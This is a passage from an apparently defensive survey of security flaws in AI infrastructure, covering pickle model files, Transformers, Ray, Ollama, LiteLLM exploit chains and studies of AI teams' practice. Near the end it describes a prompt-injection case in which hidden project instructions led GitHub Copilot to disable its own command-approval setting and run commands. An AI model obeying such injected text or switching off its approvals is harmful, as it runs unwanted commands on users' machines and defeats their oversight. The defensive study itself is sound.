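ModelScan had the fewest false alarms but could read only about 70% of the files. Fickling's allowlist flagged nearly every ordinary model, so its warnings are useless for telling good files from bad ones. Hugging Face, which uses PickleScan, had marked 2,998 of the surveyed files "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues classified all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless.

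The packaging attack works because the checker and the program it protects read different data, which is also why a guardrail can miss a request in a picture. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that even Python's own versions of pickle sometimes interpret the same file differently. A scanner based on one version may therefore incorrectly predict what another will do.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that tracks how each instruction changes the stack and the registry, then infers what the file uses each function for. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. But the researchers assembled the test from attacks they already knew, so DITTO may miss new ones.

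### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

A restricted loader checks calls against an allowlist as it reads the file, so a forbidden call never runs. PyTorch introduced one in November 2022 as the `weights_only` option and made it the default in version 2.6. The option replaces pickle's interpreter with one that calls only the few functions needed to rebuild tensors and similar simple data.

Such a short list also blocks harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the restricted mode forbids. Some libraries, such as the text-analysis library flair, therefore switch the mode off for their users. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a flair model with more than a million downloads, and the researchers had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code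 to establish that it was harmless.

The PickleBall loader builds an allowlist for each library from its source code. In testing, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. It failed to load 36 of the 51 models from the YOLO family of image-recognition models, so users of those models would still have a reason to turn the protection off.

The restricted mode also had a vulnerability, which PyTorch disclosed on 18 April 2025 as CVE-2025-32434. The researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only` switched on, in every version before 2.6.0 (PyTorch advisory, reproduced in GitHub Advisory Database, *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, 2025). PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, also accepted files in the TorchScript format and passed them to a separate loader that the allowlist did not cover. The fix stops `torch.load` from using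 that loader when the restricted mode is on.

This was an implementation flaw because the documentation described the mode as safe, but the code did not make it safe. Users who had turned the mode on to protect themselves were still exposed. PyTorch does not treat the danger of ordinary pickle loading as a vulnerability. The project's security policy, PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, describes models as programs and compares running an untrusted model to running untrusted code. The current documentation for PyTorch's *torch.load* still warns "Never load data from an untrusted source", although the restricted mode is now the default.

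### A configuration file that brought in code

Loading a model can still run untrusted code even if its weights are stored in safetensors instead of pickle, because the weights need a program to run them. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, includes programs for common model designs, but authors of unusual models can put their own Python code in the repository. The setting `trust_remote_code=False` is supposed to stop Transformers from running that code.

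CVE-2026-4372 bypassed this setting through `config.json`, the text file that describes a model's structure. According to GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), one field in the file could contain the name of another repository on Hugging Face. The field was meant for internal use, to select the code for attention, a central calculation in language models. When a user loaded the model with the standard command, Transformers downloaded Python code from the named repository and ran it with the user's full permissions. A scan of the model's weights would not have found the malicious code, because it was in the other repository.

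GitLab lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, reports in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* that it affected only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user had also installed a package called `kernels`. Version 4.56.0 came out on 29 August 2025, and the repaired version, 5.3.0, on 4 March 2026.

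SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Pluto's estimate of 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in those six months. Far fewer machines were probably at risk, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many installations lack `kernels`.

The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), is dated 24 May, more than eleven weeks after the repair. Until then, users had little reason to see the update as urgent. According to a press report reposted on longform.social, vulnerable versions still made up about a quarter of weekly installations after the disclosure, or 7 to 8 million downloads a week.

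The setting `trust_remote_code=False` blocked the known route for outside code, but not the one that developers added in version 4.56.0. An allowlist of the fields that a downloaded configuration may set would have excluded a field meant for internal use. Similar gaps may remain elsewhere in the library. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another bypass of the same setting in version 5.2.0, through nested configuration files for LightGlue, an image-matching model.

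### ShadowMQ and the spread of copied code

Pickle is also dangerous in messages. An inference server often splits a large model between several processes or machines, which exchange data as the model runs. Many servers use ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it. If a server calls this function on a network socket that accepts connections from anyone, whoever can reach the socket can run code on the machine.

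Researchers at Oligo Security found this mistake in several inference servers. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* attributes the repetition to developers copying files that contained the unsafe code from other projects, sometimes line for line. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* traces the problem to a flaw in Meta's code for its Llama models, CVE-2024-50050. Raters disagreed about the flaw's severity, scoring it 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Meta patched it in October 2024.

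The same pattern appeared in vLLM (CVE-2025-30165), SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254), Modular's Max Server (CVE-2025-60455) and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. Cyberwarzone reports that NVIDIA fixed TensorRT-LLM in version 0.18.2 and that Modular released a fix for Max Server. In November 2025, Simplicity Digital's *AI's ShadowMQ Nightmare* (2025) listed Sarathi-Serve as still unpatched and advised users of Meta's Llama Stack to run version 0.0.41 or later.

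Unlike a shared library, a copied file has no link to the original, so Meta's patch did not fix the other servers, and the maintainers of each project had to find the flaw in their own code. A CVE entry for one project doesn't identify other projects that contain the same lines. Maintainers can find such copies by searching their code for every place where it unpickles data from a network.

Pickle worked as documented in all these servers. The mistake was using it at a trust boundary. The most thorough fix is to send plain data, such as numbers and text in a fixed layout, which the receiver can check before using. Restricting the socket to the operator's own machines blocks connections from other machines, but an attacker who takes over one of the operator's machines could still use the socket to run code on the others.

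### Files that misstate their own size

A file format that stores only data can still be dangerous if the program reading it trusts the file's description of its contents. GGUF, a common format for running language models on ordinary computers, lists the position and size of every tensor. Suppose a file lists a tensor as 4,000,000 bytes but contains only 4,000. A program that doesn't check the size will read the 4,000 bytes and then 3,996,000 more from whatever comes next in its memory.

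Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, lacked a necessary length check in versions before 0.17.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) explains that Ollama read past the end of the model's data when converting an uploaded model to a more compact number format. The converted model then contained pieces of the server's memory, which could include passwords for other services and other users' conversations. Ollama does not require a login by default, so an attacker could make the server send this model to an outside address. Heartbleed, a similar leak in OpenSSL, also came from a missing length check.

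The company that found the flaw estimates in Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that it could affect 300,000 servers. The official record, CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), listed no known exploitation when it appeared on 4 May 2026. The repair checks, before reading each tensor, that

$$\text{position} + \text{size} \le \text{length of the file}.$$

Both numbers on the left come from the sender, so a program also has to make sure that adding them does not overflow.

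Memory-safe languages such as Go, Rust and Python normally prevent this kind of error by tracking the length of each array and stopping the program if it tries to read or write past the end. In C and C++, the programmer has to write the check. Ollama's faulty code is in Go, but Go and Rust let programmers bypass the checks in code marked "unsafe", for speed or to work with other languages, and the programmer is then responsible for every length. Ollama's repair adds a second length check just before the "unsafe read" described in the CVE record.

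Programs in memory-safe languages can inherit errors from components written in C or C++. vLLM is largely a Python program, but versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1 were open to an attack that combined two flaws, recorded together as CVE-2026-22778. Operating systems load programs at random memory addresses so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which addresses to target. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, a malicious video link could make vLLM reveal one of these addresses. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* adds that the address appeared in an error message, and that the second flaw was in a JPEG 2000 image decoder, which could write past the end of its memory. Together, the flaws allowed an attacker to run code on the server without logging in. Each was less useful alone, so developers should fix leaks in error messages even when they look harmless.

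PyTorch's restricted mode had memory errors too. The PyPA Advisory Database's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in version 2.10.0, that Ji'an Zhou also reported. The restricted loader did not check that a tensor's declared element count matched the data in the file. It also applied an instruction for filling dictionaries to objects of other types, which could corrupt memory and might let an attacker run code. An allowlist of functions does not prevent this, because the attack needs no forbidden function.

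Memory safety also does not prevent the attacks on pickle, Transformers and ZeroMQ described earlier. Those attacks ran ordinary Python code, which did what the attacker wanted without reading or writing outside the bounds of any array.

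## Missing authentication, permission checks and isolation

The servers in the ShadowMQ cases ran strangers' code because of a mistake in how they read messages. Other AI tools accept commands by design, and some don't check who sent them.

Three controls normally limit what people can do with a system. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example with a password or a secret key. Authorisation determines what that person may do. Isolation limits what an attacker can reach after taking over one part of the system. In a hospital that runs a language model for its staff, authentication keeps outsiders from using the model. Authorisation lets a nurse ask it questions but not change the server's settings. If an attacker takes over the server anyway, isolation keeps them from reaching the patient records on another machine.

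Many AI tools began as software for one researcher on one computer, where a login seems pointless. These tools usually listen on the address 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach. Later, a colleague needs access or the researcher moves the tool to a rented cloud machine, and someone changes the address so that the tool accepts connections from any network. It still has no login, so strangers who can reach the machine can use it too.

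### Ray's missing login

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work over a cluster of machines. It runs any program a user submits as a job. In August 2023, the security company Bishop Fox told Ray's developer, Anyscale, that two Ray components accepted jobs without a login, an issue later catalogued as CVE-2023-48022. According to Bishop Fox (2023), anyone who could reach these components could run commands on every machine in the cluster and read its data. On Amazon's cloud, Ray's machines also had full rights by default over the customer's other rented machines and storage, so the damage could spread beyond the cluster. Ray had an optional authentication mode, but it didn't let administrators grant read-only access.

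Anyscale fixed four other reported flaws but did not consider this one a vulnerability, or even a bug. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company argued that Ray exists to run its users' code, so operators have to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. It had not added a login because it feared that users would rely on it and neglect to secure their networks. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add a login later as extra protection.

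Both companies told operators to keep Ray off open networks, but they disagreed about whether Ray should protect operators who ignored this advice, as many did. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes two waves of attacks on exposed clusters, one observed in late 2023 and another in November 2025 that may have begun in September 2024. In the second wave, the attackers submitted ordinary jobs and used Ray's scheduler to run them on every machine. They mined cryptocurrency, searched for cloud credentials and shut down rival miners. They used only about 60% of the processors to avoid notice. Operators had no patched version to install, because Anyscale had left the behaviour unchanged.

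Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers on the open internet, up from a few thousand during their first investigation. The number comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and includes some honeypots, which are decoys meant to attract attackers. They confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised, so the number of clusters at risk is uncertain. But the attacks show that a warning in the documentation did not stop operators from exposing Ray to the internet.

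Anyscale announced a login for Ray in November 2025. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) describes an access token, a secret that every machine and user in the cluster must present. The feature was off by default in version 2.52.0, the first to include it. VulnCheck, which assigns CVE numbers, gave this default its own number and a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), VulnCheck withdrew the number in December because the default was consistent with Anyscale's security model and the older entry already covered the problem. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) marks that older entry as disputed.

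According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. If an operator starts a cluster by hand without a token, 2.59 gives a warning and starts it with no login, while 2.61 does not start it. In mid-November 2026, according to the documentation for the released version, operators of remote clusters still had to turn the login on themselves.

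The token addresses only part of the original complaint. All users share it, so it can't give one user fewer permissions than another. It also never expires, and anyone monitoring the network can read it if the traffic isn't encrypted. Anyscale's advice to protect the network therefore still applies.

Running Ray only on a developer's own computer was not entirely safe either. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) describes how a malicious website could use a visitor's browser to send commands to Ray on the same machine. Ray was designed to block browsers by checking a label they attach to requests, but a web page can change that label. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal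 agencies until 20 August to install the update or stop using Ray.

### How many model servers are open

Ollama, whose memory flaw the previous section described, accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to every network. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reported 293 days of scans carried out with Censys, a company that scans the internet. The scans reached 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries and recorded 7.23 million observations of them.

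Far fewer servers were open at any one time. The scans found 36% of the hosts only once. About 13% appeared in more than 100 observations, which is

$$0.13\times175{,}108\approx 22{,}800$$

hosts, and these accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. This smaller group is the better measure of how many servers an attacker could reach regularly.

Strangers can use an open server to write spam or phishing messages while its owner pays for the electricity. If the owner has connected the model to private documents, a stranger may be able to get a summary of them. The scans established that these servers were reachable, but not whether anyone had misused them. Warning the owners is difficult because many servers run on home connections, and the researchers could not classify the network of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method.

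### A gateway that started any command

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between an organisation's applications and the companies that provide its AI models. Applications send their requests to the gateway, which adds the provider's key and passes them on. The key is a secret that the provider uses to identify which customer to charge. The gateway holds all of these keys, so employees never have to handle them. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker who takes over the server gets every provider key, the secrets that decrypt stored credentials, and all the prompts and answers that pass through.

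One way to take over a LiteLLM gateway was through its function for testing tool configurations. LiteLLM can connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for such connections. Some tools run as programs on the gateway's machine, so their configuration includes the command that starts them. LiteLLM let users test a configuration before saving it, and the test ran whatever command the user supplied, with the gateway's permissions. The server checked that the user had a valid key but didn't check the user's role, so even the least privileged employee could run any command on the machine.

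CVE-2026-42271 is a flaw in LiteLLM's test functions, which did not check for the administrator role. Safety's *LiteLLM* (2026) explains that a neighbouring function, saving a configuration, already required that role, and that version 1.83.7 extended the requirement to the tests.

LiteLLM (2026) emphasised that an attacker needed a valid key. But Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that researchers at Horizon3.ai found a way around this requirement by combining the flaw with a separate one in Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM uses to handle requests. The Starlette flaw let attackers bypass authentication, so an outsider could use the two together to run commands without a key. CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw as exploited and told federal agencies to deal with it by 22 June 2026. No details of the attacks are public, so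 it is unclear whether the attackers combined the two flaws or already had keys.

LiteLLM has also had a flaw in authentication itself. With one optional login method, the server cached recently verified users and looked them up by the first 20 characters of their login token. Tokens of the same type begin with the same characters, so an attacker could forge one that matched another user's entry and take over that user's session. LiteLLM (2026) fixed this by using a SHA-256 hash of the whole token. vLLM's prompt cache had a similar flaw, since it also treated two inputs as identical when short values derived from them matched.

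### From one missing check to every provider key

Another missing role check, CVE-2026-35029, was in the function that changes the gateway's settings. Snyk's *Incorrect Authorization Affecting litellm package, versions [,1.83.0)* (2026) dates its disclosure to 3 April 2026, about three weeks before Safety published its advisory on the test function. Check Point, a security company, described it again in October together with a newer flaw. A change to the settings could expose every key in the following way:

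1. Someone with a low-privilege account asks the gateway to change a setting. The gateway confirms that the account exists but doesn't check its role, and makes the change.
2. Some settings tell the server where to find a value instead of containing it. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* explains that a setting can point to a file on the server or to an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program. Operators often keep provider keys in environment variables. The server looks up the value with its own permissions, which are much wider than the user's.
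3. Other settings name code for the server to load, which lets the attacker run a program on the gateway.
4. That program can read whatever the gateway can read, including the keys for all providers.
5. The providers accept a valid key from anyone who presents it. The attacker can therefore use the organisation's accounts from elsewhere, at its expense.

A role check at the first step prevents all of this. Isolation could have limited the damage even without that check, but the same program takes requests from ordinary users and holds the keys.

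The newer flaw, CVE-2026-59823, leaks keys more directly. It is a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports that users could direct LiteLLM's requests, which carried the provider's key, to an outside server. The flaw is rated only 5.3 out of 10 for severity, against 8.7 for the flaw in the settings function, although both can expose provider keys. A gateway can prevent such leaks by attaching a provider's key only to requests to addresses that an administrator has approved for that provider.

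Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes further missing checks. Users could create a key and choose which functions it gave access to, including those reserved for administrators. They could also change the role recorded in their own accounts. Together with a third flaw, these let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server.

| Vulnerability | What LiteLLM did not check | Fixed in version |
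|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Whether a user who changes the settings is an administrator | 1.83.0 according to Snyk, 1.83.9 according to Check Point |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Whether a user who tests a tool is an administrator | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Where a request that carries a provider key is going | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-47101 | Whether users may give their own keys administrators' rights | 1.83.14, with the rest of Obsidian's chain |
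| CVE-2026-47102 | Whether users may change their own role | 1.83.14, with the rest of Obsidian's chain |

In four of these five cases, the server identified the user but did not check whether they were allowed to do what they asked. Developers can easily miss this check when they have to add it to each function separately. Refusing every request by default is safer, because a forgotten rule then locks out a legitimate user instead of letting an attacker in.

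Updating does not cancel keys that an attacker has already copied, just as Debian's patch did not repair weak keys already in use. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Check Point advises operators to replace their provider keys if there is any sign of unauthorised access before the update. Check Point also recommends testing what a restricted account can do, since the server may not enforce the permissions shown on the settings page.

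### When a model chooses the command

An agent is a language model with tools, such as programs that edit files or run commands. The model chooses which tool to use, often after reading text from outsiders. This makes authorisation harder, because prompt injection in a web page can lead the agent to run a command that the logged-in user is allowed to run but never wanted. The software around the model therefore has to decide which actions need the user's approval, and the model must not be able to change those rules.

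GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, lacked this protection until Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-53773) in August 2025. Copilot normally asked the developer before running a command, but it could edit project files without approval, including the settings file that controlled whether it had to ask. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a project could lead the model to turn off the approvals and then run commands on the developer's computer. As in LiteLLM's settings function, the software guarded the dangerous action but not the settings that controlled it. An agent needs to ask for approval before it edits any file that sets its own permissions.

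Missing authentication is more dangerous when a model has tools, because a stranger who can send it a prompt may be able to use those tools. Over 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS scans reported supporting tools, and the researchers considered this the most severe risk they found. But this figure counts servers that can work with tools, and many of their owners may never have connected one.

Isolation can also fail during testing, and in 2026 misconfigured test environments let AI models reach outside systems.

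## How AI teams' engineering practice differs from security engineering

Logins and role checks are old techniques, but Ray shipped without a login and LiteLLM shipped without some role checks. One explanation is that AI teams work differently from teams that build secure software. Surveys and interviews support part of this explanation, but most date from 2020 to 2023, and they mainly covered attacks on models, such as adversarial examples, rather than faults in ordinary code.

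Microsoft's methods are a useful standard for comparison. In July 2001, the Code Red worm spread through the company's web server software by exploiting a one-line error in code that ran by default. The following January, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired its programmers with security experts to fix known bugs. This work grew into the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of routines for finding flaws before customers receive the software. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that 122 organisations had adopted some form of it. They also cite a 45% fall in reported vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and a 91% fall between the 2000 and 2005 versions of Microsoft's SQL Server database. Other changes between versions may have contributed to these falls.

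### Secure software, unprotected models

Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a machine-learning developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. All of them knew the Security Development Lifecycle, and the large ones followed it more formally. But 22 of the 25 that gave a clear answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

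The same organisations had a process for securing their other software, so a general ignorance of security can't explain this result. The sample included no startups and consisted mostly of organisations in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, so typical companies may have been even less prepared.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, looked for the reasons. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for an average of 80 minutes each. They recruited them through a freelancing website without mentioning security, so as not to attract only people interested in it. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models, and only one had implemented a defence. The researchers identified three kinds of barrier:

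- Exposure: employers and courses did not require people to learn about these attacks, and much of the material was in research papers that they found hard to follow.
- Assessment: people could not tell whether their own models were vulnerable or under attack.
- Implementation: deadlines, budgets and the division of work between teams discouraged them from adding defences.

The interviews establish that these barriers exist, but 21 freelancers are too few to show how common each one is.

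### Threat models and worst cases

Security engineers try to write the threat model before the code, because it determines what the code has to check. Most of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed started from what the AI model had to do. Only one, who worked for a defence contractor, remembered an assignment that explicitly covered attacks on models.

Some participants made mistakes when the interviewers asked them to consider such attacks. One, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples. In fact, an attacker can construct them by sending queries, without any knowledge of those systems.

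A threat model adopted late is also hard to apply. Ray's developers designed it for trusted users only, and the login they added later still could not give users different permissions.

When testing a model, a data scientist usually measures its average performance on typical inputs, while a security engineer looks for an input that breaks the system. A fraud detector can score 95% accuracy on a test set that contains no disguised payments, even if a criminal could disguise any payment to get past it. If criminals later slip 10 disguised payments in among 100,000 real ones, the measured accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points.

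No participant in the study by Mink and colleagues monitored models for attacks. Some tracked accuracy after release, which could reveal an attack that ruins a model's performance but would probably miss a few disguised inputs. Others tried to break their models before release, and one promised colleagues "a treat if you can break the model". But these tests mostly covered accidental problems, such as negative numbers, unusual formats and long sentences, whereas an attacker would search systematically for an input that makes the model fail.

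A fault in a defence can improve the usual metrics. The private training code whose noise was 4,096 times too small achieved excellent accuracy for its claimed level of privacy. Too little noise makes a model more accurate, so its developers have little reason to question it. Ordinary security tests can also miss faults, such as the one in Apple's signature check, but that error did not make the product look better than its competitors.

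### From research code to products

Many AI tools begin as code written for a research paper. Researchers usually get more credit for new methods than for maintaining old code, so a published defence may be hard to use in a product. Participants told Mink and colleagues that research papers rarely explained how to apply a technique in practice. One said that reproducing published results was "never straightforward". Several would have used a ready-made defence in a popular library, but none knew of one.

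AI security research also concentrates on laboratory conditions. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 80% used standard benchmarks and 89% tested only neural networks. In a real product, the model is one component among many, and an attacker may never see its output directly. At Facebook, for example, several systems help decide whether to block a post, so a spammer cannot simply query one classifier until a message passes.

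Studies of code repositories suggest that research software often lacks basic maintenance. *Project smells* (2022) reports that nearly half the open-source machine-learning projects in an earlier study struggled to manage their dependencies, the outside packages their code needs. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) used OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that scores projects from 0 to 10 on security practices such as having a security policy and restricting changes to the main code. The median score was 2.9 for 5,937 research projects, compared with 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source organisation. Research projects run by a community or foundation scored 3.6, so much of the gap may come from how people maintain a project rather than from its scientific purpose. The study covers research software in general, not specifically AI,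 and a low score does not prove that the code is vulnerable.

Pressure for speed creates further risks. Users notice when a library runs faster, but they cannot see that its random numbers are predictable or that a shared cache can leak information to an attacker. Developers therefore have a reason to choose fast defaults, as they did for Opacus's random numbers and vLLM's prompt cache.

Companies face a similar trade-off when a defence makes a model less accurate. One participant in the interviews by Mink and colleagues said a bank would not accept lower accuracy because errors cost it money. Another said project schedules were so short that there was "no time nor energy to develop security defenses".

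These incentives plausibly cause some of the flaws, but the interviews and repository studies do not measure how many. Developers also make mistakes that no incentive encourages. For example, SmartNoise SQL tracked the privacy budget incorrectly and blocked queries that users should have been allowed to run.

### Who is responsible for security

An attack on a model can begin in one team's work and cause damage in another's. If someone plants false examples in the training data, the model may misbehave only after release. But the data scientists Mink and colleagues interviewed often did not know how other teams had collected their data, and one data engineer did not know what the models would be used for. One participant described the security staff as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with them.

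When the interviewers asked who was responsible for protecting the models, participants named security staff, web developers, the IT department or the company's owner. Only one had a team dedicated to the problem. Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts expected the algorithms in TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure because large companies had published them. Some organisations that rented models from a cloud provider expected the provider to handle security. When data scientists rely on security staff, and security staff rely on the developers of machine-learning libraries, a company may have nobody checking the model.

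Independent review can fill this gap only if the reviewers understand both security and machine learning. A security specialist who would spot a missing login may not know how clipping affects the sensitivity of a gradient, and a data scientist who does know may never ask who can connect to the server.

Few people know both machine learning and security. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners, recruiting them mainly through direct messages, including in online communities for machine learning. Of these, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, but only 34.5% reported knowledge of security. Respondents who knew about attacks on models were more concerned about them.

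A recent but much smaller survey had similar results. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Concern about attacks was associated with security education and experience, but not clearly with a background in machine learning. The evidence is weak because the survey had so few participants and used several statistical tests, and it cannot show whether companies' practices have improved since 2020.

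### Reporting and patching flaws

Security engineers normally ask people to report vulnerabilities privately, so they can prepare a patch before announcing the flaw. Users then have to install the patch, even when the flaw is in a dependency.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) examined the code repositories of 52 open language models. Of those that listed their dependencies in a configuration file, 75.8% included at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Some of these vulnerabilities may be harmless, because a project does not necessarily use the faulty part of a package. But only 17.3% of all the repositories had ever accepted a change that dealt with a vulnerability.

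Maintainers who updated a dependency usually did so quickly, with a median delay of 11 days after the repaired version came out. The larger problem was that most projects had no record of such updates. Some repositories may exist mainly to accompany a research paper and have nobody assigned to maintain them.

Attackers have also become faster. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models affect the search for software vulnerabilities, cites figures from the security company Mandiant for software in general. In 2018 and 2019, the first known attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch. By 2023 the average had fallen to 5 days, and the estimate for 2025 is a week before the patch. Even an operator who installs every update immediately may therefore be too late.

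Ordinary open-source projects have trouble with disclosure too. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025) found 787 security-related reports posted publicly in 58 repositories that already had a private reporting channel. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) compared two groups of repositories with published vulnerabilities and found that 69.3% of one group had a security policy, but only 39.5% of the other did.

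### Is ordinary software any safer?

Most flaws in AI software are of familiar kinds. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components that a bug bounty programme for AI software listed as targets. Five researchers then examined each one to see whether an attacker needed a language model to exploit it.

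| Type of vulnerability | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to language models | 2,772 | 96.0% |
| In software for language models, but exploitable without one | 75 | 2.6% |
| Exploitable only through a language model | 41 | 1.4% |

The 75 vulnerabilities in the middle row resemble those in other software, such as flaws that let a user read files outside the permitted folder. The group of 41 excludes doubtful cases, so the true number may be somewhat higher. Public vulnerability lists mainly record faults in particular products and may leave out general weaknesses of models, such as susceptibility to prompt injection.

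This similarity does not show whether AI projects have more flaws than other projects. Liu and colleagues tried to compare the packages that language models depend on with Python packages in general. Half the vulnerabilities in the language models' dependencies took more than 56.2 months to be discovered, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of 698 Python packages. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI dependencies receive less scrutiny.

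But the two groups also differ in ways unrelated to AI. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 71% of the vulnerabilities in the language-model group. Django is a general tool for building websites and Ansible is one for managing computers, so part of the comparison is between two sets of ordinary software. The studies also examined different periods, and a later study can include old flaws that took longer to discover.

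Simple counts of vulnerabilities are also hard to interpret. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 897 different CVE numbers in online discussions of 94 machine-learning projects, but a discussion can mention a flaw in someone else's software, and the study has no comparable count for projects outside AI. Growth in such counts would be just as hard to interpret. According to *SoK*, the number of CVE records for all software more than doubled in 2026, possibly in part because language models made vulnerabilities easier to find.

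The claim that AI developers write less secure code than other programmers is unproven, although they clearly repeat known mistakes. A fair test would compare AI projects with other projects of similar age, size, programming language and popularity, and search both groups equally hard for vulnerabilities. No published study appears to have done this.

AI developers can also point out that cryptographers took decades to develop their current practices and still made serious errors. Anderson described failures in cash machines in 1993, yet Debian broke its random number generator in 2006 and Apple's signature check failed in 2014. DP-SGD dates only from 2016, so its developers have had less time to learn which mistakes are common and to build tools that catch them.

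Openness also makes AI software look worse. Cebere and colleagues could find privacy faults in open-source libraries because anyone can read and run the code. A company that keeps its code secret may have just as many faults, but outsiders cannot count them. The banks in Anderson's survey also kept their failures secret.

Errors in privacy accounting or robustness certificates are understandable in a young field, where developers had few examples to follow. A server without a login or a program that unpickles messages from untrusted senders is harder to excuse, because developers already knew how to prevent those problems and fixing them required no research on AI.

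### Attacks on models or ordinary flaws first?

Security teams have limited time and money, so they must choose which flaws to fix first. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers generally use simple methods because they want to reach their goal with as little effort as possible. An attacker who can get past a spam filter by trial and error does not need to calculate its model's gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why his team should prioritize adversarial examples when many more common attacks already evaded detection.

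The survey by Grosse and colleagues supports this view. Of the 139 practitioners, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five of those 24 described an attack on a model, and two of the five doubted that anyone had acted intentionally. Four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and six described data breaches. The other nine gave too little detail. Practitioners answering an open question about security challenges mentioned ordinary security problems 35 times and attacks on models 21 times.

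Kumar and colleagues got a different answer when they asked each organisation which attack on a list would hurt it most. Poisoned training data came first, with ten votes, and nobody chose flaws in software dependencies. The contrast suggests people's priorities depend partly on how researchers ask the question. It also suggests people can underestimate ordinary flaws, since the confirmed attacks on Ray and LiteLLM exploited missing checks in the software rather than deceiving a model.

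Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), calculate when a company should train a model to resist adversarial examples. Such a model is usually less accurate on normal inputs. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the loss of accuracy in the robust one and $p$ the share of inputs that come from attackers. A normal error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attackers' inputs wrong no more often than normal ones. Rearranged, their formula says that the robust model is worthwhile if

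$$p\,c_a\,(A-z) \;>\; (1-p)\,c_n\,z .$$

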